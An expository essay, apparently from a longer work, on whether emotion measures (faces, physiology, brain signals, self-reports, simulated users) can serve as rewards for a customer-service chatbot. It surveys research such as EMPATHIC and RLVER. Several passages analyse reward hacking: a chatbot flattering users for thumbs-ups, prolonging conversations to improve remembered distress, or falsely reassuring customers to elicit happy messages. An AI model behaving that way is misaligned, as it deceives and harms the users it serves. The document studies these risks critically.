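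Software that detects a smile and reports happiness relies on $P(\text{happy}\mid\text{smile})$. Most experiments on how people move their faces estimate $P(\text{smile}\mid\text{happy})$ instead, by showing people something that should make them happy and recording what their faces do. Barrett and colleagues therefore set four conditions for reading an emotion from a face:

- Reliability: people usually make the face when they feel the emotion.
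- Specificity: they rarely make it when they don't.
- Generalizability: both patterns hold across studies, situations and cultures.
- Validity: independent evidence shows that the person really was in that emotional state.

They count a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence of reliability or specificity, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

How strongly a smile indicates an emotion depends on both its reliability (how often people with the emotion smile) and how often other people smile. Suppose half of an energy company's customers are relieved at the end of a video call, and 35% of the relieved ones smile. If only 5% of the others smile, a smile indicates an 88% chance of relief. If 30% of the others smile out of politeness, the chance is 54%, barely above the 50% for all customers.

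Facial expressions have shown weak reliability as signs of emotion. Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expression predicted for the emotion in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with rates for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. Few studies report how often people make the expression without feeling the emotion, so specificity is mostly unknown.

Some of the clearest failures in measuring emotion involve the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and supposedly shows sincere happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter said he was. A customer typing alone at home has no audience, so her face may show even less of what she feels.

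Barrett and colleagues summarize the evidence from different kinds of study as follows:

| Kind of evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous faces of adults in developed countries | weak | unknown |
| Faces that those adults pose on request | weak to strong | unknown |
| Spontaneous faces in small, remote societies | unknown | unknown |
| Faces of infants and toddlers | unsupported | unsupported |
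| Observers in developed countries choosing an emotion from a list | moderate to strong | unknown |
| The same kind of observers using their own words | weak to moderate | weak |

The stronger results come from studies in which people pose an emotion or pick one from a short list. These tasks may mainly test shared beliefs about what emotions look like. Even posed faces vary when skilled actors work from detailed scenarios. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyzed photographs of actors responding to such scenarios, which covered 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial expressions that were moderately reliable and specific to the emotion.

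Studies outside industrialized societies also count against the idea that facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tend to see the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the expression of fear, as a threat. Two studies in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. A company with customers from many backgrounds could therefore misjudge the emotions of some groups more than others.

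### The dispute over the size of the link

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of the same six emotions in three meta-analyses. Emotion and expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions, and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The intensities of the reported emotion and the expression had an average correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

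Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that certain emotions evolved with their own signals, drew the opposite conclusion. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, point out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology. They also object to some exclusions, such as that of amusement studies from the main analysis of happiness, and expect a broader selection to give larger effects.

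The objection about exclusions could change the estimate, but the comparison with other effects in psychology shows only that faces and feelings are related. The company needs to know how often it would misjudge customers' feelings from their faces. If feeling and expression both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.30, then of any two customers, the one with the stronger expression has the stronger feeling about 60% of the time. If a reward model were trained on such comparisons, about 40% of its labels would be wrong.

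A weak signal can still help a company compare two chatbots, because errors average out over many customers. Suppose one chatbot leaves customers half a standard deviation happier than the other. With a perfect measure of happiness, the company would need about 63 customers per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a signal that has a 0.30 correlation with happiness, it would need about 700 per chatbot. This assumes that neither chatbot has learned to make people smile without making them happier, the way the flattering chatbot got thumbs-ups from users it hadn't helped.

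The predicted expressions may also be too crude. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzes 45,231 videos of people reacting to evocative material, along with their reports of what they felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of experience, which is a good reason to fit a recognizer to people's reports rather than to six standard facial expressions. But individuals differed enormously, so the recognizer could still be unreliable for any one person.

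Some basic emotion theorists no longer rely on the face alone. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and include voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body among the signals. These other signals could supply information that the face lacks, but the evidence on voices is thin. According to *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions*, researchers have studied voices much less than faces, and mostly with recordings of people portraying an emotion. Unlike an actor, a customer on the phone about a debt may be trying to hide her worry.

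van Heijst (2025) argues that the question of which camp is right gets in the way of useful collaboration, because the two theories address different features of emotional processes. That may be true of the theories, but the company still needs an error rate.

### Changes over time and errors by the camera

Even for one person, the link between face and feeling may change over time. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) filmed 72 people playing six rounds of a video game with a robot partner. The robot came over to help three times in the middle two rounds, but only once in the last two, at the end. People's faces moved less during the later visits. The change in the robot's behavior could explain some of this, but expressiveness also fell between the first and last visits of the middle rounds. In a second experiment, a robot photographed 40 people, and their expressiveness declined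 slightly over the session. A model trained on people's first reactions could therefore misclassify people as disappointed when they have only grown used to the robot.

Software also has to detect facial movements before it can interpret them. Barrett and colleagues report that automated systems agree with trained human coders more than 90% of the time when the lighting is good and people pose facing the camera. In a 2017 competition that used everyday images, accuracy was below 83%. The best systems have probably improved since then. But even perfect detection would show only that the customer smiled, which is weak evidence of what the customer felt.

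### Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity

Bodily signals seem more objective because nobody has to judge whether a pulse has risen, but someone still has to decide what the rise means. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a "fingerprints hypothesis", in which each emotion has a typical pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and sweating. Under this hypothesis, individual episodes may vary, but the pattern remains distinctive enough to identify the emotion.

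Meta-analyses do not support the idea that each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes. The 2018 meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, which Barrett and colleagues describe as the most comprehensive, found no reliable set of changes for any emotion category. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Individual studies often find patterns that distinguish emotions, but the patterns differ from study to study, even when the researchers use the same methods and draw participants from the same population.

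Bodily signals are better for measuring broad features of a feeling than for identifying specific emotions. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* separates valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) from arousal (how intense or activated it is). Skin conductance and pupil size relate more to arousal, while heart rate and facial muscle activity relate more to valence. A skin conductance sensor on a customer's wrist might therefore show that she is worked up during a call, but not whether she is angry or delighted. It would also react if she climbed the stairs while talking.

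Some newer evidence is more supportive of the idea that emotions have distinct bodily patterns. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched short clips chosen to produce five emotions. The researchers searched for recurring bodily states without using the clip labels, and found that the states appeared more often with some clips than with others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue or the order itself may have contributed to these differences.

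Brain imaging has the same problem of interpretation. The search for a single brain region for each emotion failed, according to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*. The amygdala, for example, takes part in fear but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Researchers have since looked for patterns spread across many regions. Barrett and colleagues compared the patterns reported by three research groups and concluded that these patterns do not replicate across studies, though they allow that current instruments may be too coarse.

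The usual method can also make such patterns look more meaningful than they are. As *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains, researchers decide in advance which emotions exist, choose films or music that separate them as clearly as possible, and train a classifier to recover the labels. If all the "fear" clips are dark and fast, the classifier may learn to detect the brain's response to dark, fast films. It would then score well in the experiment but fail to detect fear in everyday situations, such as when someone reads an electricity bill.

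### What people report, and when

Because no objective marker of emotion is available, most researchers ask people what they feel. Researchers most often check facial movements against these self-reports, although Barrett and colleagues list several weaknesses. People can have an emotion without noticing it, some have great difficulty putting feelings into words (alexithymia), and everyone has to translate an experience into the words or scale on offer. For the chatbot, self-reports are still the only measure that involves asking users directly about what the company cares about.

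People's reports of their emotions depend on when they are asked. Participants in *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling* rated single moments in films, and these ratings often did not match an earlier overall judgment of the whole clip. Some mismatch is expected, since a sad film can contain a joke. Memory also distorts people's reports.

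*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) showed that people sometimes choose to repeat the more painful of two experiences. Volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most said they would rather repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Patients' later ratings of how bad the procedure had been depended mainly on the worst moment and the final minutes, and hardly at all on its length.

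This pattern, known as the peak-end rule, means that the two kinds of report can rank the same conversations differently. Suppose a customer rates her distress each minute from 0 to 10, and that she later remembers the average of the worst minute and the last:

| Conversation | Distress each minute | Total | Remembered distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6, 8, 8 | 22 | 8 |
| The same, with two milder minutes added | 6, 8, 8, 5, 4 | 31 | 6 |

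A chatbot that minimizes total distress would end the conversation after three minutes. If the company instead rewards it for reducing the distress the user remembers, the chatbot learns to keep the user for two more unpleasant minutes so that the conversation ends with milder distress.

Momentary ratings are difficult to use as rewards because a reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards, so the total depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose a chatbot's customers rate how good they feel each minute from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. A 12-minute conversation that feels neutral throughout scores 60, while a two-minute conversation rated 10 each minute scores 20. Relabeling the same scale from −5 to 5 changes the scores to 0 and 10, which reverses the ranking. The choice of zero therefore determines whether the chatbot learns to prolong conversations, but a questionnaire doesn't establish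 where zero should be.

The company can avoid some of this by asking about the right moment. To answer "How did the chat make you feel?", the customer has to remember the conversation. "How worried are you about the bill today?", asked a week later, is about a present feeling and is closer to the company's goal. A single answer still doesn't measure how the customer felt during the six days in between, when they may have slept badly.

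### The reference standard

An emotion recognizer's accuracy is how often its output agrees with a reference, which is often something other than what the person felt. Developers may use observers' labels, the instructions given to actors, or the emotion a film was meant to produce. A recognizer can match any of these well without detecting what anyone felt.

In an early study, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a cookie, then took it away and placed it out of reach. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that they were expressing anger. Years later, members of the same research program decided that these facial movements showed distress or unpleasantness in general. A recognizer trained on the original labels could have identified "anger" almost perfectly while detecting only scowls.

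Observers' labels also depend on what the observers know about the situation. In the study of professional actors, people rated the photographs differently when they could read the scenario behind each one. Two teams labeling the same faces could therefore produce different reference labels for the same recognizer if only one team knew the scenarios.

Suppose observers watch recorded calls and label each customer as relieved or not relieved. Their labels match the customers' own reports 60% of the time, and a recognizer's output matches the observers' labels 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the recognizer's output matches the customers' reports $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=58\%$ of the time. Training on more observer labels could raise the recognizer's reported accuracy, measured against those labels, from 90% to 100%, but its match with the customers' reports would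 rise only to 60%.

Language models can also score highly on emotion tests without access to anyone's feelings. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six models five tests designed for people. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the human samples. The test questions describe people in emotional situations and ask what they would feel or what would help, and the test designers fixed the correct answers in advance. The result shows that the models contain a great deal of knowledge about how emotions usually work, which should help a chatbot choose a considerate reply. But the answers were not checked against any real person's feelings, so the result cannot show whether a model would detect that a particular customer's "fine, thanks" meant she had given up.

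Comparing measurements of emotion with people's own reports is a harder test. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* describes an experiment in which one person in a video call spoke under conditions meant to produce anger, joy or sadness. The speakers reported feeling each emotion most strongly in the condition meant to produce it. Measurements of their faces showed no significant difference in anger or sadness between the conditions. Facial joy was lower in the sadness condition, but about as high in the anger condition as in the joy condition.

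A chatbot rewarded for facial joy would have received almost no extra reward for moving these speakers from anger to joy. The experiment doesn't establish whether the measurement missed subtle expressions or the speakers' faces didn't show their anger. It also uses self-reports as the reference, and participants may have guessed what each condition was supposed to make them feel. Still, a face measure that fails on emotions people are willing to report is unlikely to work better on emotions they would rather hide.

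Barrett and colleagues extend this point to the whole field, noting that every available measure of emotion depends on human judgment at some stage. An observed link between a facial expression and an emotion is therefore always agreement between judgments, whether the participant's, an observer's or the scientist's. A company has to rely on someone's judgment too, but it can choose whose matters most. For relief, that is surely the customer's.

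### Legal limits on inferring emotions

The European Union has restricted emotion inference partly because of this evidence. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings Barrett and colleagues identify. Under the ban, the energy company could not scan the voices of its call-center staff for frustration to rate their work. The ban doesn't cover its customers, but the Act requires companies to tell people when a system reads their emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices. The Act's definition of emotion recognition is limited to biometric data, so it doesn't include inferring worry from what a customer types.

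In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interaction services, which include chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft asked providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026.

Detecting an emergency is easier than scoring ordinary relief, because people in extreme distress sometimes say so. But detectors of rare states produce many false alarms. If one user in 1,000 is in extreme distress, and a detector catches 80% of such users while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, fewer than 2% of the people it flags are in extreme distress. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads a member of staff to ask a gentle question. But the flags would be nearly useless as a reward signal, because the chatbot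 would learn mostly from the detector's mistakes.

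## Experiments that read reward from people's reactions

A reward model can learn from people's reactions without identifying the emotions behind them. If people usually frown when an agent does something they dislike, the agent can learn from the frown whether it shows anger, disgust or concentration. Researchers therefore record reactions in a setting where they know the reward, train a model to predict the reward from the reactions, and then use the model in settings where they have only the reactions.

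The energy company could film volunteers during support calls whose outcomes it knew, then use the model to score calls with customers who agreed to be on camera. Most experiments of this kind aim to use implicit feedback, meaning reactions people show without intending to teach the agent. The method grew out of earlier work in which people deliberately taught agents by pressing keys.

### From key presses to faces

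In TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone, a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these presses. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write the prediction as

$$\hat R_H(s,a)=\mathbf w^{\top}\Phi(s,a)$$

where $\Phi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and $\mathbf w$ is a list of weights. When feedback $h$ arrives, the agent corrects the weights:

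$$\mathbf w\leftarrow\mathbf w+\alpha\bigl(h-\hat R_H(s,a)\bigr)\Phi(s,a)$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. If the agent expected 0.2 and received +1, the correction is proportional to 0.8. People take a moment to react, so TAMER divides the credit for each press among the agent's recent actions, weighting each action by the probability of the delay between it and the press.

In the method's original form, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval and ignores what comes later. This makes learning fast. In a version of the video game Super Mario Bros, one of the researchers trained an agent to reach 120 points in 12 attempts, while a standard reinforcement learning method needed about 500 attempts. But ignoring what comes later is safe only if people consider later consequences before they press a key.

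People also press keys often early in training and rarely later on. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a trainer's face could replace the missing key presses. They set up the Mario game in a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each trained an agent for up to 15 minutes in front of a camera. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would help train the agent, although only the key presses did. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard with the scores of the family members or friends training beside them.

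After excluding 63 people, mostly because they had misunderstood the task or pressed keys at random, Li and colleagues had 498 trainers and about 207,000 key presses. They trained a neural network to look at two seconds of video around each press and predict whether the trainer had approved or disapproved. They always tested it on people it had not seen in training:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
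| No leaderboard, not told that faces count | 66% |
| Told that faces count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. The best result came from people who were competing and deliberately making faces, so it is the weakest evidence about implicit feedback. A customer alone at home with a bill is more like the visitors in the first row.

Li and colleagues then replaced every key press in the recordings with the network's prediction and trained new agents on the result. In the three conditions with lower accuracy, these agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the real key presses, simplified to positive or negative. Agents learned very little from predictions with 66% or 73% accuracy, even though these were clearly better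 than chance.

Even this test was easier than real use would be. The network processed a face only when the trainer had just pressed a key, so every expression it processed came while the trainer was judging the agent. Without the key presses, it would also have to detect which expressions were about the agent, since, as Li and colleagues point out, someone may smile for unrelated reasons.

### Smiles at mistakes

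A simpler approach is to assign each facial expression a reward in advance. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) had a small robot car learn to get through a maze while a camera filmed a person's face. Software classified the person's expression, and the car received +1 for happiness and −1 for anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze.

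The car could learn despite these errors partly because the method also uses the ordinary reward for reaching the goal and gradually gives human feedback less weight during training. The energy company has no such reward. The rule itself may also be wrong, and the errors that causes don't average out.

Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, asked 11 people to teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. The robot sometimes danced it wrongly on purpose. Two observers counted people's reactions while the robot demonstrated the moves for each arm or leg:

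| Reactions per demonstration | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |

All four reactions were more common when the robot made a mistake. Hayes and colleagues describe smiles and nods as typical responses to correct dancing, but in their counts smiles were about twice as frequent during mistakes. A robot that treated smiles as +1 would have learned to dance badly, at least with these people. The numbers are rough because there were only 11 participants, which is also why the researchers didn't run significance tests.

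The number of reactions also varied widely, from hardly any in three participants to about 78 in one, with an average of about 32. Another participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot it had done the dance correctly.

### Paying people to want something

Fixed rules for interpreting reactions are unreliable, so it makes sense to learn from data what reactions mean. But that requires knowing what people wanted when they reacted. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) addressed this by paying participants according to how well the agent they watched performed, which gave them a reason to want it to succeed.

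The researchers treat the person's reward function, $R^{\mathcal H}$, as the hidden part of the problem. The agent sees reactions that depend on $R^{\mathcal H}$ and must maximize the total reward under it. In the first stage, the researchers choose a known reward $R$ and pay observers according to it, so that $R^{\mathcal H}$ should roughly match $R$. They can then label every moment of the recording with its reward and train a model on the labels. In the second stage, they use the model to interpret reactions to an agent whose reward nobody has supplied.

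The first stage used a simulated taxi, Robotaxi, on an 8×8 grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Each point was worth a dollar to the participant watching. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips according to its score. At the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card.

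Several details were meant to make people care and react. Participants first drove the taxi themselves, so that they understood the game. They chose which vehicle to lease, although the vehicles differed only in appearance. The taxi repeatedly picked at random whether to pursue passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, so it often drove straight toward something that would cost its owner money. The researchers told participants only that their reactions were being recorded "for research purposes", so as not to encourage them to signal to the taxi.

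Seventeen people took part, mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20. Each sat in an isolated room and watched three sessions. Fourteen of them also watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling.

### How the model reads a face

Before training a model, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched a participant's face beside a version of the game that disguised the objects as colored shapes, then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and guessing averages 0.

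The six researchers averaged 0.21, meaning they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one significantly better than chance after a correction for multiple tests. One scored below zero. The faces contained some information, but most of the researchers couldn't use it reliably, even though they knew what to look for.

The researchers then labeled seven gestures in the videos: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowning eyebrows, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Nods tended to follow good events and frowning eyebrows tended to follow bad ones, usually about a second and a half later. Smiles were common but did not correlate strongly with either, which fits the counts from the dancing robot. Reactions to losing one dollar and losing five looked similar.

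Their model works in four steps:

1. A program called OpenFace measures the movement of facial muscles and the position of the head in each video frame.
2. A Fourier transform, which finds repeating patterns, picks out the rhythm of nods and head shakes.
3. A neural network encodes the facial and head measurements separately and then combines them.
4. The network outputs a probability for each possible reward: +6, −1 or −5.

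The researchers also trained the network to predict the gesture labels and added a further penalty for confusing good events with bad ones. The network took no input from the game, so they could apply it to other tasks without changing its inputs.

One reaction says little, so the agent combines many. Let $m$ be a possible assignment of the three rewards to the three kinds of object, of which there are six. After each event $q$ and reaction $x$, the agent updates its belief:

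$$P(m\mid q,x)\propto P(q\mid x,m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose the taxi hits the same kind of object five times, and each time the network gives a 50% probability to +6 and 20% to −5. Each reaction multiplies the odds that the object is worth +6 rather than −5 by 2.5, so five reactions multiply them by about 98. Combining reactions this way works if the network's mistakes are unrelated to one another. If someone always laughs at crashes, the network repeats the same mistake and the agent becomes steadily more certain that crashes are good.

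### What EMPATHIC found

Cui and colleagues tested the model on one held-out session from each participant. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance ($p=0.0024$), and still did so without the gesture labels ($p=0.0207$). These results show that the participants' faces contained information about the reward that a computer could extract. The model had trained on other recordings of the same 17 people, so the tests don't show whether it would work on strangers.

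Ten new people then watched a taxi that updated its belief and changed its behavior as they reacted. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than a random policy would. In seven, the assignment it rated most likely at the end put passengers first, which leads to the best behavior. Two of the six assignments put passengers first, so random guessing would pick one of these in about three sessions out of ten, and in seven or more only about 2% of the time. The result is probably not luck, although the taxi had high confidence in its answer in only three sessions.

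These sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the researchers recruited friends and ran the test in their own homes. The friends received no payment and had no practice drive, which the researchers suspect made the results worse. Without payment, the live test also lacked the incentive that fixed what people wanted. The friends presumably hoped the taxi would do well, but nothing in the experiment guaranteed it.

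Cui and colleagues used the robot arm to test whether the model could transfer to another task. The arm earned 2 points for putting an aluminum can in the recycling bin and lost 1 for any other object. They prepared eight movements of less than 20 seconds each, and each participant watched seven of them. The model scored how positive each face looked throughout a movement, and the researchers averaged the scores across participants. The resulting ranking of the movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking ($p=0.034$).

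That is a good result for a model trained only on reactions to a taxi. But it covers only eight movements and the same participants as before, and it depends on averaging over many viewers.

The model failed to predict anything further ahead than the next event. Cui and colleagues also tried to predict from people's faces how good each action was for the taxi's future earnings, but none of these models did better than always predicting the average. They suspect this is because two neighboring moments can look almost the same but have different labels. Faces were useful for recognizing crashes that had just happened, but not for predicting where the taxi was heading. The energy company needs a longer-range prediction, since it wants to know how the customer will be in a week.

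### Money, attention and the incentive to amuse

Paying people for outcomes removes the main difficulty of the earlier emotion studies, which had to trust people's own accounts of what they felt. If picking up a passenger earns someone six dollars, the experimenter knows without asking that the pickup was good for that person. The developers of the restaurant telephone service similarly assigned each caller a goal, but payment also gives people a reason to care about the result.

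This method only works for rewards an experimenter can hand out. An energy company could pay volunteers whenever its chatbot moved a bill to the following month. But the model would then learn how people look when they have earned a few dollars, which may differ a lot from how they look when they can stop worrying about a debt.

The participants also only had to watch. A customer may be cooking or looking after a child during a call, and her frown may be unrelated to the chatbot. Cui and colleagues describe studying people who are busy with other tasks as a natural next step, along with accounting for people's changing expectations of the agent.

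More importantly, the experiment didn't test an agent that learns to elicit the reactions themselves. The taxi used faces as evidence about which objects were valuable, then pursued those objects. It could affect a face only by driving into things. A chatbot rewarded for the predicted positivity of a customer's face could learn to flatter her, as in the earlier thumbs-up example.

Some earlier robots had a reward of this kind. Li and colleagues describe a robot chess companion for children, built by Leite and colleagues, that chose among supportive responses and received the change in the child's measured mood as its reward. Gordon and colleagues put a robot tutor in preschool classrooms with 34 children for two months and rewarded it for how engaged and pleased their faces looked. The tutor adapted its motivational strategies to each child, but a happier face might mean only that the robot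 had learned what makes that child smile.

### Reactions that depend on what came before

EMPATHIC's model uses only a few seconds of video, without the minutes before. The two datasets in REACT suggest that this earlier context is important. Candon and colleagues found that people's faces moved less as they grew used to a robot. The photography experiment also had the opposite trend, with people becoming more expressive over the four actions the robot took before each photograph, such as telling a joke or changing its pose.

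A model that ignores this history would underrate replies tried later. Suppose a chatbot on a video call tries brisk replies for the first ten minutes and gentle ones for the next ten. If customers like both equally but their faces move a third less in the second period, the gentle replies would seem to get less reward, and the chatbot would settle on the brisk ones because it tried them first. Trying the replies in random order would remove this bias from the comparison, but the score of any single reply would still depend on when the chatbot gave it.

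A reaction can change in meaning as well as in strength. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a person may be amused by a robot's first mistake and annoyed by its third. Some participants began to nod only after the robot had made a mistake, apparently to acknowledge that it was now getting the move right. Their nods meant that the robot had improved, not simply that the move was good.

REACT's participants also gave explicit feedback, by pressing keys during the game or rating the photography robot's actions. Researchers can therefore use the data to train models that take history into account. They could also use it to test the incentive to amuse, because two of the robot's actions, telling a joke and asking the person to smile, can produce a smile without making the robot a better photographer.

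### Signals from the brain

People can control their facial expressions, for example to be polite, so some researchers have looked for a reaction that people can't control. When a person notices an error, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) can detect a brief change in the brain's electrical activity, called an error-related potential. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used this signal as a robot's reward. The robot had to learn to recognize a person's hand gestures while also learning which action each gesture called for.

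With seven people and a simulated robot, their system detected the signal with 91% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions. That was enough for the robot to learn, and the researchers then repeated the test with a real robot. The 91% is much higher than the 66% to 78% for faces in the museum, although the tasks and conditions differed.

The signal can reveal only errors that the person notices, so it would miss a false claim about a late fee if the person didn't realize it was false. The method suits a robot whose wrong actions are easy to see.

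Newer experiments have extended this work, but they aren't much larger. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used a dataset of EEG recordings from 12 people. For nearly all of them, agents given the decoded signal learned faster than agents given only a sparse reward, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate for that person. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) treats the signal as a matter of degree instead of a yes or no, and notes that many earlier systems had to be recalibrated for each user.

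Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, measured blood flow at the front of the brain with a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead. They recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple video games. In the watching tasks, the researchers sometimes made the agent switch to bad actions, and they used those switches to label the recordings. Their models classified performance as good or bad with an average F1 score of 67%, and into three levels with a score of 46%. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Models trained on other people's data transferred poorly, but adding a small sample of a new person's data raised the F1 score by 17% with two levels and 41% with three.

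In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on brain recordings from 21 people. The robot learned faster when the researchers used the brain signal to adjust its estimates of how valuable each action was. Using the signal to adjust the reward itself made little or no difference. Adding random errors to the signal reduced the improvement, which suggests that the signal was responsible for it.

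These labels came from comparing the robot's performance with policies known to be good. The researchers acknowledge that a participant might have judged the robot differently. Cui and colleagues had tried to prevent such disagreement by paying participants. Without payment or some other incentive, a brain signal that predicts the label shows that people's brains respond to good and bad performance, but it doesn't show what they wanted.

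### Reactions in ordinary conversations

This research still takes place mostly in laboratories. A mini review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found 13 studies from the last nine years that met its criteria, all in laboratories. The newer brain-signal experiments have 12 to 25 participants, about as many as EMPATHIC had in 2020 and far fewer than the museum study.

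People react to chatbots in writing, so their reactions can be collected outside the laboratory. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models for language models on users' follow-up messages in real conversations. Its rubric scores each of these messages on a scale up to 5. "Okay, next question" is neutral and scores 3. A 4 requires clear positive emotion and a message that builds on the answer, such as "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?", and a 5 requires explicit satisfaction.

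This gives researchers natural reactions to the kind of agent they want to train, and those reactions are far more varied than reactions to a taxi on a grid. But the researchers don't know what each user wanted. Nobody paid these users according to the quality of the answers, so the rubric has to define in advance what each reaction means, much as the robot car's rule did for faces.

When a reaction is unclear, the rubric lets the rater judge the chatbot's answer instead, raising the score to 4 if the answer was good or lowering it to 1 if it was poor. This is sensible for a question about a formula, which the rater can check. When the rater does this for a worried customer who writes "fine, thanks", the label records the rater's opinion of the answer rather than the customer's reaction. Clear reactions can also mislead, since a customer whom the chatbot has falsely reassured may write a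 happy message that builds on the answer, which fits the description of a 4.

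## Experiments with simulated users who report feelings

When a customer sends a chatbot a happy message, the company can't always tell whether the chatbot helped or misled her. Some researchers avoid this problem by replacing her with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in difficulty and reports that person's feelings as a number after each reply. A chatbot can then practice on thousands of conversations, each with a reward, without anyone having to phone or film real users.

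A simulated user's emotion score is easy to obtain because the user is fictional. A company that trains on this score assumes that the replies that raise it would also make real customers feel better.

### A user with a hidden intention

In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a chatbot this way at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their simulated users come from SAGE, a testing framework that mostly the same researchers introduced two months earlier in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, something the user wants from the other person but must not state outright.

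A language model takes a few lines of everyday conversation and a personality trait and writes a persona, such as an impatient 28-year-old singing teacher who loves the gym. It then writes the background story, including what happened, what the person has already tried, and which kinds of reply will raise or lower their mood. For example, a simulated energy customer might have fallen behind on her bill after losing shifts at work, and secretly want someone to agree that it isn't her fault.

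After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator goes through five steps:

1. Summarize what the chatbot was trying to express.
2. Decide whether the reply fits the user's goal and hidden intention.
3. Describe the user's thoughts and feelings about it.
4. Raise or lower the user's emotion score by up to 10 points.
5. Write the user's next message in a tone that matches the new score.

The score runs from 0 to 100. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at 0 the conversation has failed. Otherwise it ends after at most ten turns, although the paper's appendix gives a fixed eight. The reward for the whole conversation depends only on the last score, $e_T$:

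$$r=\frac{e_T}{100}$$

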